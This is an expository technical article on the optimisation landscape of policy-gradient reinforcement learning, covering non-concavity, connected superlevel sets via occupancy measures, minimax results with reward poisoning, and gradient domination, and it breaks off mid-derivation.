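# The optimisation landscape of policy optimisation in reinforcement learning: superlevel sets, stationary points and the success of gradient methods

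## The return as a function of the policy's parameters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. At each step the program, or *agent*, observes the current state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the state changes. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total reward, and then move all the parameters a small step in the direction that increases it. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers and, increasingly, large language models.

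The expected total reward is a surface over the space of parameters, with the height at each point giving the performance of the policy there. Optimisation researchers call this surface the function's *landscape*. Its shape matters because a gradient method uses only the slope at its current point. Following the slope leads to the top if the surface has one summit and no level ground elsewhere, but it may lead to a lower summit if there are many.

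### States, policies and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution ρ of starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. The process is called Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The definitions here follow *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

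A policy π assigns to every state s a probability π(a|s) for each action a. Fix one policy and let the agent follow it from state s. The *value function* V(s) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ], starting from s,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E averages over the chance in the policy and in the transitions. Since no reward exceeds 1, V(s) never exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the gain or loss from choosing a once instead of letting the policy choose.

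The *return* J, the average of V(s) over the starting distribution ρ, is the height of the landscape. A 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus shows that one policy is best from every starting state at once, so raising the value from one state never requires lowering it from another.

It also matters where a policy spends its time. The *state visitation distribution* is

d(s) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s),

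the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s; the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying d(s) by π(a|s) gives the share for each state-action pair, known as the occupancy measure.

A chain of two decisions is enough to show most of what follows. In the first state the agent goes left or right. Left ends the run with nothing. Right leads to the second state, where left again earns nothing and right earns a reward of 1. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities of going right in the two states. Without discounting, the return is the probability of two right choices in a row:

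J(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁·θ₂.

### Ways of writing a policy

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ in the chain are probabilities. This is the *direct parameterisation*, which uses one number for each state and action, equal to π(a|s). These numbers must be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state, so the parameters lie in a bounded region, and a gradient step that leaves the region must be projected back into it.

The *softmax parameterisation* removes the constraint. Each state-action pair gets a score θ(s, a), which may be any real number, and the policy exponentiates and normalises:

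π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b).

This is much closer to practice, because a neural network can output the scores. But no finite scores produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state exists only as a limit, as some scores go to infinity. Optimal policies are typically of this kind.

Both parameterisations give a *full policy class*, because the direct one contains every stochastic policy and softmax can approximate any of them arbitrarily closely. A *restricted policy class* contains only some stochastic policies. Examples are log-linear policies, which compute each score as a weighted sum of fixed features, and most neural networks. Any problem with more states than a computer can list requires a restriction, but a restriction can also be deliberate. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo,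 2019) studies a two-state problem in which the best policy is to go right in both states, and considers only policies with a single parameter, the probability of going right regardless of state.

### The policy gradient theorem

To climb the landscape one needs its slope. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the formula that gives the field its name. In the notation above it reads

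∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a).

The factor d(s) weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so a state the agent never reaches contributes nothing. The factor ∇π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that most rapidly raises the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action. The constant 1/(1−γ) converts d(s), which is normalised to sum to one, into expected discounted visits.

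The formula has no derivative of d(s), even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The proof shows why. Applying the product rule to V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)·Q(s, a) gives one part containing ∇π and another containing ∇Q. Because Q(s, a) is an immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, ∇Q is γ times the average of ∇V(s′). The same step then applies to ∇V(s′), to the states after s′, and so on indefinitely. Each state along the way contributes its own ∇π·Q term, weighted by the discounted probability of getting there, and those weights add up to d(s)/(1−γ).

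This makes the gradient easy to estimate from experience. Since ∇π equals π·∇log π, the inner sum is an average over the actions the agent takes, so one can run the policy and average the results. REINFORCE, Ronald Williams's early policy-gradient method, replaces Q(s, a) with the rewards observed after the action.

Sutton and colleagues also point out that the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting any function of the state from Q leaves the formula unchanged. The usual choice is V(s), which turns Q into the advantage. This often makes the estimates less noisy, as Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, note. The substitution fails for the direct parameterisation, where the formula treats every entry as a separate number and nothing keeps the sum at 1. The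 two gradients are

- direct: ∂J/∂π(a|s) = d(s) · Q(s, a) / (1−γ)
- softmax: ∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1−γ)

Because the softmax gradient contains an extra factor of π(a|s), the score of an action the policy almost never takes barely changes, however good the action is.

The theorem is easy to check in the chain. The derivative with respect to θ₂ is θ₁, the probability of reaching the second state. The derivative with respect to θ₁ is θ₂, the value of the second state.

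### Why the return is not concave

A function is *concave* if the straight line between any two points on its surface never passes above the surface. Concave functions are comparatively easy to maximise because any point where the slope is zero is a global maximum.

The chain's return is neither concave nor convex. It is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so concavity would require at least 1/2 at the midpoint, but the return at (1/2, 1/2) is 1/4. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the return is t², which curves upward. Along the other diagonal, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), it is t(1−t), which curves downward.

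Agarwal and colleagues use essentially this chain to prove that the return is not concave under the direct and softmax parameterisations. For softmax, they choose scores that make the probability of the right choice 3/4 in both states, which gives a return of 9/16. Reversing the sign of every score lowers the probability to 1/4 and the return to 1/16. The midpoint of the two sets of scores is all zeros, which makes the choices equally likely and gives a return of 1/4. A concave function would be at least 5/16 there, the average of the two returns. The same three policies prove the direct case, since 1/2 is also halfway between 3/4 and 1/4.

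The return is not convex in the policy's parameters because it multiplies action probabilities from successive decisions. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the exact gain of a new policy over an old one as an average over the old policy's runs, in which each advantage is multiplied by the ratio of new to old probability for every action taken so far. If only the most recent ratio is kept, the expression is linear in the new probabilities. With two or more ratios, parameters from different states multiply each other and the expression is no longer convex. The return of a problem with a single decision is therefore linear under the direct parameterisation.

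Under softmax, the return is not concave even in that case. With two actions, rewards 1 and 0, and a score difference x in favour of the better action, the return is 1/(1+e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that is convex for negative x. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses gradient ascent for language-model policies that apply a softmax to a linear score of each response. Its objective, which includes a regularising term tied to a reference policy, is also "not globally concave".

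### Where a climb can stop

A *stationary point* is a point from which no permitted direction improves the return to first order. Without constraints, this means ∇J(θ) = 0. With constraints, it means ∇J(θ)·(θ′−θ) ≤ 0 for every permitted θ′. The gradient can then be nonzero, as long as every direction that improves the return to first order leaves the permitted set. The point (1, 1) in the chain is stationary even though its gradient is (1, 1), because both components point towards probabilities above 1.

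A *local maximum* is a point whose return is at least as high as that of every nearby point, though there may be higher points elsewhere. A *saddle point* is a stationary point from which the return rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. A *superlevel set* is the set of all parameters whose return is at least some level λ. It is *connected* if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays in the set. For the chain, the superlevel set is the part of the unit square on or above the curve θ₂ = λ/θ₁, which is connected for every λ.

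The chain has one bad stationary point, (0, 0), where both derivatives are zero and the return is 0, the worst possible. Raising θ₂ alone does not help because the agent never reaches the second state, and raising θ₁ alone does not help because the agent then goes left in the second state. The landscape depends on where training runs start. If a small fraction μ of them start in the second state, the derivative with respect to θ₂ at (0, 0) is μ, so the point is no longer stationary.

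Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* that, for a function with no special structure, the usual theorems guarantee only that a method reaches a point with a small gradient. That point may be a global optimum, a poor local one or a saddle. Random noise can move a method off a saddle, but the guarantees then extend only to approximate local optima, which may still be poor. Many non-convex problems are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve all their instances unless P = NP.

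For a long time, policy-gradient theory guaranteed only convergence to a stationary point, which Agarwal and colleagues call the field's "folklore guarantee". Sutton and colleagues described their theorem as showing convergence to a "locally optimal policy", but it proves only that the gradient tends to zero, which can also happen at a saddle point. In the two-state problem of Bhandari and Russo, gradient steps from a small starting value move to the opposite end of the parameter's range and stay there, even though the one-parameter class contains the optimal policy.

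Yet gradient methods often do reach good policies, and in some settings they are proven to. Bhandari and Russo show that every stationary point is globally optimal in finite problems when the policy class contains all stochastic policies and the starting distribution covers the relevant states. They show the same for some classic control problems with well-chosen restricted policy classes. The return is non-concave in these cases too, so non-concavity alone cannot explain why some problems are harder than others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that non-concavity is "not the fundamental challenge" for typical policy-gradient methods, and attribute more of the difficulty to insufficient exploration. The question is which features of the landscape allow gradient methods to succeed.

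One possible explanation for the success of gradient methods is that the return has no suboptimal stationary points. Where this holds, the general guarantee of reaching a stationary point becomes a guarantee of reaching an optimal policy. Gradient domination, the quantitative form of this property, bounds the gap to the optimal return by a multiple of the gradient's size and also yields rates of convergence.

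The other candidate is that all superlevel sets are connected. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove this in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* for the full policy class and for certain large neural networks. Any two policies with return at least λ can then be joined by a path along which the return never falls below λ. This rules out an isolated local maximum below the global maximum, because every path away from such a point initially lowers the return. It does not rule out flat regions elsewhere or show how fast gradient methods converge. Given two optimal policies, a designer can move along the path between them and choose one that uses less energy or is easier to build, with no loss of return. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether connectedness can also make training algorithms faster or more reliable.

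## Why superlevel sets are connected when every policy is available

A superlevel set is connected if any two policies in it can be joined by a path that stays inside the set. The straight line between two policies, along which every action probability changes at a constant rate, can leave the set, as in the two-state problem of Bhandari and Russo.

At each step of this problem the agent is in the left state or the right state and chooses where to be next. Staying left costs 1, staying right costs nothing, and switching states costs 2. The return is minus the total cost. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, use a discount factor of 0.8 and start runs on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. The policy "always left" then has an expected cost of 5.4, while "always right" is optimal with an expected cost of 1.2.

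The straight line between the two consists of the policies that go right with the same probability θ in both states. From the second step on, the agent is on the right with probability θ, whatever it did before, so each of these steps costs (1−θ)(1+3θ) on average. The first step costs 1.4 − 0.2θ. The discounted weights of the later steps add up to 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4, which gives

cost(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

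The cost climbs from 5.4 to about 6.67 at θ = 0.325 and is still 6.3 halfway along the line, then drops to 1.2. The set of policies with cost at most 5.4 therefore contains both ends of the line but no point on it with θ strictly between 0 and 0.65. If the agent can behave differently in the two states, mixing the policies' occupancy measures instead of their action probabilities gives a better path.

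### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy π, from here on η, multiplies the share of time in each state by the probability of each action there:

η(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s).

The entries are non-negative and add up to 1. For the two policies at the ends of the line they are:

| Policy | In left state, stay | In left state, move | In right state, move | In right state, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
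| Always left | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.88 |

An agent that always goes left can be in the right state only at the first step. It starts there with probability 0.4, and the first step accounts for a fifth of the discounted time, so the agent spends 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of its discounted time in the right state.

The return is the sum of all rewards, each weighted by the share of time in which the agent collects it:

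J = 1/(1−γ) · Σ r(s, a) · η(s, a).

For "always left" the cost is 5 · (0.92·1 + 0.08·2) = 5.4, as before. The formula is linear in η, so all the curvature of the landscape comes from converting a policy into its occupancy measure. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, show that each entry of η is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, of degree at most the number of states.

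The conversion back is a division. Adding up η(s, a) over the actions gives d(s), and

π(a|s) = η(s, a) / d(s).

If the agent never visits s, then d(s) is zero and any choice of action probabilities in s is consistent with η.

Only some tables of shares belong to a policy, because the time an agent spends in a state has to match the rate at which it arrives there. For every state s,

Σₐ η(s, a) = (1−γ) · ρ(s) + γ · Σ P(s|s′, a′) · η(s′, a′),

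where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The first term on the right counts runs that start in s and the second counts arrivals from elsewhere. These equations are linear, and together with the requirement that no entry is negative they describe a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Every table in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy.

Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear program. Manne and De Ghellinck each formulated it this way in 1960. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, so some optimal policy is deterministic. In the two-state problem the polytope is a quadrilateral. Its corners correspond to always going left (objective value 5.4), always going right (1.2), staying in the starting state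 (3) and switching sides at every step (10).

### The proof

Zeng and colleagues prove their theorem for the average reward per step over an endless run. Without discounting, d(s) is the long-run share of time spent in s, and the balance equation means that one more step leaves these shares unchanged. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the process is *ergodic* under every policy. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed period longer than one step. Each policy then has exactly one long-run distribution over states, which gives every state a positive share.

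Take two policies π₁ and π₂, both with return at least λ, and call their occupancy measures η₁ and η₂. For α between 0 and 1, mix these:

η_α = (1−α) · η₁ + α · η₂.

Dividing by each state's share of time turns the mixture into a policy:

π_α(a|s) = [ (1−α)·d₁(s)·π₁(a|s) + α·d₂(s)·π₂(a|s) ] / [ (1−α)·d₁(s) + α·d₂(s) ].

The denominator is never zero, because d₁(s) and d₂(s) are positive. So π_α changes continuously with α, from π₁ at α = 0 to π₂ at α = 1.

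So far η_α is just a table of numbers, and it remains to check that an agent following π_α really does divide its time in this way. Write d_α for the denominator, (1−α)·d₁ + α·d₂. Suppose the agent's state is distributed according to d_α and the agent takes one step under π_α. The probability that it lands in s′ is

Σ P(s′|s, a) · π_α(a|s) · d_α(s).

The factor d_α(s) cancels the denominator of π_α, which leaves

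(1−α) · Σ P(s′|s, a)·π₁(a|s)·d₁(s) + α · Σ P(s′|s, a)·π₂(a|s)·d₂(s).

The first sum is d₁(s′), because d₁ is the long-run distribution of π₁ and another step under π₁ leaves it unchanged. The second is d₂(s′) for the same reason. The total is d_α(s′), so a step under π_α leaves d_α unchanged. By ergodicity, π_α has only one such distribution, so d_α is its long-run distribution and η_α is its occupancy measure.

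Linearity does the rest:

J(π_α) = (1−α) · J(π₁) + α · J(π₂) ≥ λ.

The return changes linearly along the path from one endpoint's value to the other's, so it cannot fall below the lower of the two. The whole path therefore stays in the superlevel set, which makes the set connected.

The construction can be understood through an agent that tosses a weighted coin once, before the run begins, and then follows either π₁ or π₂ for the whole run. By definition, this agent's expected shares of time are η_α. The policy π_α reproduces those shares with no memory of the toss. In each state, it acts like π₂ with the probability that an agent found in that state is following π₂. The straight line corresponds to tossing the coin again at every step, with the same odds in every state. In the two-state problem, this makes the agent switch repeatedly between the policies and incur a penalty of 2 each time.

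Zeng and colleagues note that the result also holds for discounted returns. Discounting by γ is equivalent to restarting the run from ρ with probability 1−γ at every step, and the long-run shares of the restarting process are the discounted shares of the original process.

### The path in the two-state problem

On the path from "always left" to "always right", the probability of going right is 0.12α/(0.92 − 0.8α) in the left state and 0.88α/(0.08 + 0.8α) in the right state. The last column of the table gives the cost on the straight line at θ = α.

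| α | Goes right from left state | Goes right from right state | Cost on the occupancy path | Cost on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.550 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 4.35 | 6.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.917 | 3.30 | 6.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.971 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.990 | 1.62 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Along the occupancy path, the agent becomes likely to stay on the right before it becomes likely to cross over from the left, so by the time it crosses often, it no longer comes straight back.

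The slopes at the starting point explain the difference. Under "always left", the agent spends 4.6 discounted steps in the left state, where moving right once costs 1.8 more than staying. It spends 0.4 discounted steps in the right state, where staying once saves 1.2. Raising the probability of going right therefore increases the cost at a rate of 4.6 · 1.8 = 8.28 in the left state and reduces it at a rate of 0.4 · 1.2 = 0.48 in the right state. The straight line raises both probabilities equally, so the cost rises at a rate of 7.8. The occupancy path raises each in proportion to d₂(s)/d₁(s), the time "always right" spends in the state divided by the time "always left" spends there. That ratio is 0.12/0.92, or about 0.13, on the left and 0.88/0.08 = 11 on the right. Along this path the cost changes at a rate of 8.28 · 0.13 − 0.48 · 11, or −4.2, which equals the total change from 5.4 to 1.2.

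Other paths are also safe. Müller and Montúfar show that if two policies differ in only one state, the straight line between them is also a straight line in occupancy measures, so the return along it stays between the two endpoint values. One can therefore change the policy first in the right state, which lowers the cost from 5.4 to 3, and then in the left state, which lowers it from 3 to 1.2. Unlike following the occupancy path, changing one state at a time requires choosing a safe order, since starting with the left state raises the cost from 5.4 to 10.

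### What ergodicity contributes

The proof uses ergodicity to divide by d(s) and to conclude that d_α is the long-run distribution of π_α because π_α has only one. Both steps fail in the two-state problem if we measure average cost per step instead of discounted cost. The agent then spends all its time on the left under "always left" and all its time on the right under "always right". The mixture puts a share of 1−α on staying left and α on staying right, so for every α strictly between 0 and 1 the division gives the policy "stay put". Under that policy the agent remains where it started, so on average it spends 0.6 of the time on the left and 0.4 on the right, whatever α is. The mixture is therefore not the policy's occupancy measure, except at α = 0.4, and the path constructed in the proof jumps at both ends.

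*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) describes which occupancy measures fixed policies may fail to produce without ergodicity. It treats problems in which some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the agent eventually leaves for good. From a given starting state, fixed policies can then produce every occupancy measure in the interior of the polytope and every corner, but they may miss other points on its boundary, such as the mixture of staying left and staying right. The missing points do not affect the best attainable return, since a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner.

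Discounted problems are easier because every policy has exactly one discounted distribution d over states. Only the division in the formula for π_α can fail, and it can't if every state has a positive probability ρ(s) of being the starting state, because d(s) is at least (1−γ)·ρ(s). In the two-state problem, this lower bound is 0.12 for the left state and 0.08 for the right. If some states can never be starting states, a policy may spend no time in them, and the formula must be modified.

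### The improvement path of Müller and Montúfar

Müller and Montúfar published that repair two years before Zeng and colleagues, in an appendix to a paper mainly about agents that do not see the full state. For agents that do see it, they prove that a continuous path leads from every policy to an optimal one and that the return never falls along the path. Superlevel sets are therefore connected, since any two policies in a superlevel set are joined to the same optimal policy by paths that stay in the set. Zeng and colleagues present their connectedness theorem as the first and do not cite this result.

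The argument mixes the occupancy measure of the given policy with that of an optimal policy and divides, as above. The resulting path can be discontinuous if the optimal policy visits a state that the given policy does not. In that state, the division yields the optimal policy's action probabilities for every α > 0, so the policy would have to jump at the start. Müller and Montúfar avoid this by adding an initial segment to the path, on which the policy changes only in states it never reaches. This affects neither its occupancy measure nor its return. After that, the path is continuous and the return rises at a constant rate.

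The chain of two decisions, with return θ₁·θ₂, illustrates both stretches of the path. At (0, 0) the agent always goes left in the first state and never reaches the second. The preliminary stretch raises θ₂ from 0 to 1 while the return stays at 0. The second stretch raises θ₁ from 0 to 1, and the return rises with it. The return never falls along this path out of the worst policy, even though (0, 0) is a stationary point.

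The two theorems differ in their assumptions and conclusions. Müller and Montúfar's theorem allows for states that a policy never visits, as usually happens when an agent explores badly. For average rewards, they still assume a unique long-run distribution. Their theorem also gives a path along which the return never decreases, and if each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, the return strictly increases until it is optimal. However, the path's endpoint depends on the reward function, since it is an optimal policy for that reward. Zeng and colleagues connect arbitrary pairs of policies directly, extend the theorem to certain large neural networks, and draw a further conclusion from the fact that their path does not depend on the reward.

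### One path for every reward function

The formula for π_α depends on the two policies and, through d₁ and d₂, on the transition probabilities, but not on the reward. With any other costs in the two-state problem, the path in the table would be the same, and the policy's cost would still change linearly along it.

Zeng and colleagues call this property *equiconnectedness*. A family of functions is equiconnected if any two points can be joined by a single path along which no function in the family falls below the lower of its values at the two endpoints. This is stronger than requiring each function to have connected superlevel sets, which would allow a different path for each function.

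They use it to analyse a contest between a learner, who picks a policy, and an adversary, who picks the reward function from a set C in order to make the learner's return small. C is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members, and it is closed and bounded. If the learner has to commit first, the best return it can guarantee is

max over π of min over r in C of J_r(π).

If the adversary has to commit first, the learner can secure

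min over r in C of max over π of J_r(π).

The second number is never smaller than the first, since seeing the opponent's move is an advantage. A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the two are equal. The game then has a Nash equilibrium, a policy and a reward function from which neither side gains by deviating alone. John von Neumann proved this for matrix games in 1928. Maurice Sion's 1958 generalisation requires the maximising player's superlevel sets to be convex, and the straight line in the two-state problem shows that they are not convex here. Zeng and colleagues instead adapt a theorem from a 1995 survey by Stephen Simons, which requires the payoff to be equiconnected in the learner's choice and convex in the adversary's. The convexity holds because J is linear in r.

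An argument with two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, shows why connectedness can replace convexity. Suppose that under every mixture of r₁ and r₂, including r₁ and r₂ themselves, some policy earns more than λ. Then a single policy earns at least λ under both. If none did, the superlevel sets of r₁ and r₂ at level λ would not overlap. A policy's return under a mixture is the same mixture of its returns under r₁ and r₂, so any policy that earns at least λ under the mixture must earn at least λ under r₁ or r₂. The mixture's superlevel set would therefore lie within the two separate sets, and since it is connected, it would lie entirely within one of them. As the mixture changed from r₁ to r₂, its superlevel set would have to switch from the set of r₁ to the set of r₂ at some point. But a policy that earns strictly more than λ under one mixture also does so under any mixture close enough to it,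 so the superlevel sets of nearby mixtures share a policy and must lie in the same set. The switch is therefore impossible, and some policy must earn at least λ under both rewards.

For a third reward function, we repeat the argument using only the policies whose return under it is at least λ. This requires the intersection of several superlevel sets to be connected. Two connected sets can overlap in two separate pieces, as two crossed horseshoes do. Here the intersection is connected because the same path works for every reward function and so stays in all the sets at once. A limiting argument then extends the result from finitely many reward functions to all of C.

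For the full policy class, the minimax equality also has a shorter proof. If the learner chooses an occupancy measure η and the adversary chooses a reward r, the payoff Σ r(s, a)·η(s, a) is linear in each choice. Both choose from convex, closed and bounded sets, so Sion's theorem applies. The proof by equiconnectedness gives the same result while working with the policy parameters themselves.

### Poisoned rewards and altered transitions

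Zeng and colleagues work out an application to *reward poisoning*, a model due to Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic. An attacker knows the whole problem and wants the learner to adopt a target policy. The attacker replaces the true reward function with the closest one, in squared distance, under which the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by a fixed margin. A learner who trusts the poisoned reward adopts the target policy, which may be arbitrarily bad under the true reward.

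A cautious learner considers every true reward function that the attack would have turned into the observed one, and maximises its return under the worst of them. The minimax theorem applies if this set of candidates is convex. Since J is linear in the reward, the attacker's requirement that the target policy win by a margin is a list of linear inequalities, and the rewards that satisfy them form a convex polyhedron. The attack moves the true reward to the nearest point of this polyhedron, and the points that share the same nearest point always form a convex set. Hence maximising over policies and minimising over candidate rewards gives the same value in either order, and there is a least favourable true reward for which the cautious policy is also optimal.

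The converse fails. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that in a zero-sum game, the equilibrium response may be only one of several best responses to an equilibrium strategy. Take a single decision between two actions with rewards x and 1−x, where the adversary chooses x between 0 and 1. The least favourable choice is x = 1/2, where every policy earns 1/2. Only the policy that picks each action half the time earns 1/2 for every x. A learner who computed the least favourable reward and then trained against it alone could easily end up with a policy that earns less than 1/2 for some values of x.

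The theorem covers adversaries who alter rewards. An adversary who alters the transitions changes d₁ and d₂, and therefore the path, so no single path works for all the adversary's choices. The return is also not linear in the transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which one number between 0 and 1 sets all the transition probabilities together. For every policy in the example, the return is strictly concave in that number, but the minimax theorem requires it to be convex, and the value depends on which player chooses first. The order does not matter if the adversary chooses the transitions out of each state separately, from convex, closed and bounded sets.

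### A path between known endpoints

Computing π_α requires both policies and the share of time each spends in every state. A gradient method has one policy and the gradient at that point, and it is still searching for the better policy that the construction takes as given. The theorem proves that a path exists, but the learner still has to find it.

Some algorithms use the linear problem underlying the theorem. One family solves an optimisation problem over the whole polytope of occupancy measures at every update, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Policy optimisation takes much less because it changes the action probabilities in each state separately. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, connect the two approaches for problems in which an adversary picks new losses in every episode. They design a state-by-state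 update and prove that the local changes together solve a single optimisation problem over occupancy measures. The best earlier regret guarantees for state-by-state methods were worse than those for the polytope methods by a factor of the episode's length, where regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. By analysing all the states jointly, Li and Tsuchiya remove that factor when the transitions are unknown and match the best known guarantee. Their analysis needs the return to be linear in the occupancy measure, but does not use the fact that superlevel sets are connected.

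## Stationary points and gradient domination

A gradient method is guaranteed to end at an optimal policy only if the size of the gradient at its current policy bounds how much return is left to gain. This holds in the full policy class, provided that training runs reach the states an optimal policy would visit. The proof starts from a formula for the difference between the returns of two policies.

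### The performance difference lemma

Take two policies π and π′ and let their runs start from the same distribution. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d′(s) · Σₐ π′(a|s) · A(s, a),

where d′(s) is the share of time that π′ spends in state s and A is the advantage function of π. An agent that switches from π to π′ gains the advantages, measured against π, of all the actions it takes under π′.

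Agarwal and colleagues prove this with a telescoping sum. Let the agent follow π′ and collect rewards r₀, r₁, and so on, and let V be the value function of the other policy, π. In the sum of all terms γᵗ·(γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)), everything cancels except −V(s₀). Therefore

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … − V(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ · [ rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ].

The left side averages to J(π′) − J(π). On the right, rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) averages to Q(sₜ, aₜ), so the bracket averages to the advantage A(sₜ, aₜ). Summing the discounted advantages and grouping them by state gives the lemma.

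The two-state problem shows how this formula differs from the gradient, which weights the advantages by the time the current policy spends in each state, not the time the new policy would spend there. Under "always left", going right has an advantage of −1.8 in the left state and 1.2 in the right state. Weighting these advantages by the time "always right" spends in each state gives a gain of 5 · (0.12 · (−1.8) + 0.88 · 1.2) = 4.2, the whole difference between the two policies. Weighting them by the time "always left" spends there gives −7.8, the initial slope along the straight line.

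### The gradient domination lemma

Training runs need not start where the finished policy will start. Let ρ be the starting distribution by which we judge a policy and μ the one from which training runs start, and write J_ρ and J_μ for the two returns. Let d*(s) be the share of time an optimal policy π* spends in s when runs start from ρ, and d(s) the share of time the current policy π spends there when runs start from μ. For the direct parameterisation, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

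J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ maxₛ [ d*(s)/d(s) ] · G(π),

where

G(π) = max over policies π̄ of (π̄ − π) · ∇J_μ(π).

G(π) is the largest first-order gain from moving from π to any policy π̄. It is never negative, because π̄ = π gives zero, and it equals zero exactly when π is a stationary point. So if the ratio is finite, every stationary point is optimal.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to π and π*:

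J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · Σₐ π*(a|s) · A(s, a).

The inner sum is an average of advantages, so it is at most the largest advantage in that state, M(s) = maxₐ A(s, a). This gives

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · M(s).

The gradient contains d(s) where this expression has d*(s). Multiplying and dividing by d(s), and then replacing each ratio with the largest one, gives

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ maxₛ [ d*(s)/d(s) ] · 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) · M(s).

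Replacing the ratios is valid only because M(s) is never negative. The advantages of π average to zero under π, so at least one of them is zero or more.

It remains to show that Σₛ d(s)·M(s)/(1−γ) equals G(π). A policy π̄ that always takes the best action has average advantage M(s) in every state, so the sum is the maximum over π̄ of Σ d(s)·π̄(a|s)·A(s, a)/(1−γ), taken over all states and actions. Replacing π̄ by π̄ − π leaves this sum unchanged because the advantages average to zero under π. We can then replace A by Q, because the two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action, and the differences π̄(a|s) − π(a|s) add up to zero in each state. Each difference now multiplies d(s)·Q(s, a)/(1−γ), which is the corresponding entry of the gradient, so the maximum is G(π).

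The ratio d*(s)/d(s) still depends on the current policy. But d(s) is at least (1−γ)·μ(s), since the first step of each run contributes that much, and so

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ D/(1−γ) · G(π), with D = maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s).

D, the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, compares the time an optimal policy spends in a state with the probability that a training run starts there.

In the two-state problem, the only change to "always left" that gives a first-order improvement is staying in the right state. This gives G = 0.48, and the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s) is 11, so the lemma bounds the gap by 11 · 0.48 = 5.28. The true gap is 4.2. Because G is positive, "always left" is not stationary in the full policy class, although it is stationary in the one-parameter class of Bhandari and Russo.

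The same ratio determines how fast the action probabilities in each state initially change along the occupancy path from π to π*. The initial slope of the return along this path equals the whole gap to the optimum. A policy that is far from optimal can therefore have a small gradient only if the path initially changes its action probabilities very fast in some state, which happens only where the optimal policy spends much more time than the current policy does.

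### Training runs that miss a state

The chain of two decisions with return θ₁·θ₂ shows that the inequality fails without the ratio. At its bad stationary point, (0, 0), G is zero but the gap is 1, so no constant multiple of G bounds the gap. The optimal policy reaches the second state in every run, but the policy at (0, 0) never does.

Now let half of the runs start in the second state. The return becomes

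½·θ₁·θ₂ + ½·θ₂ = θ₂·(1 + θ₁)/2.

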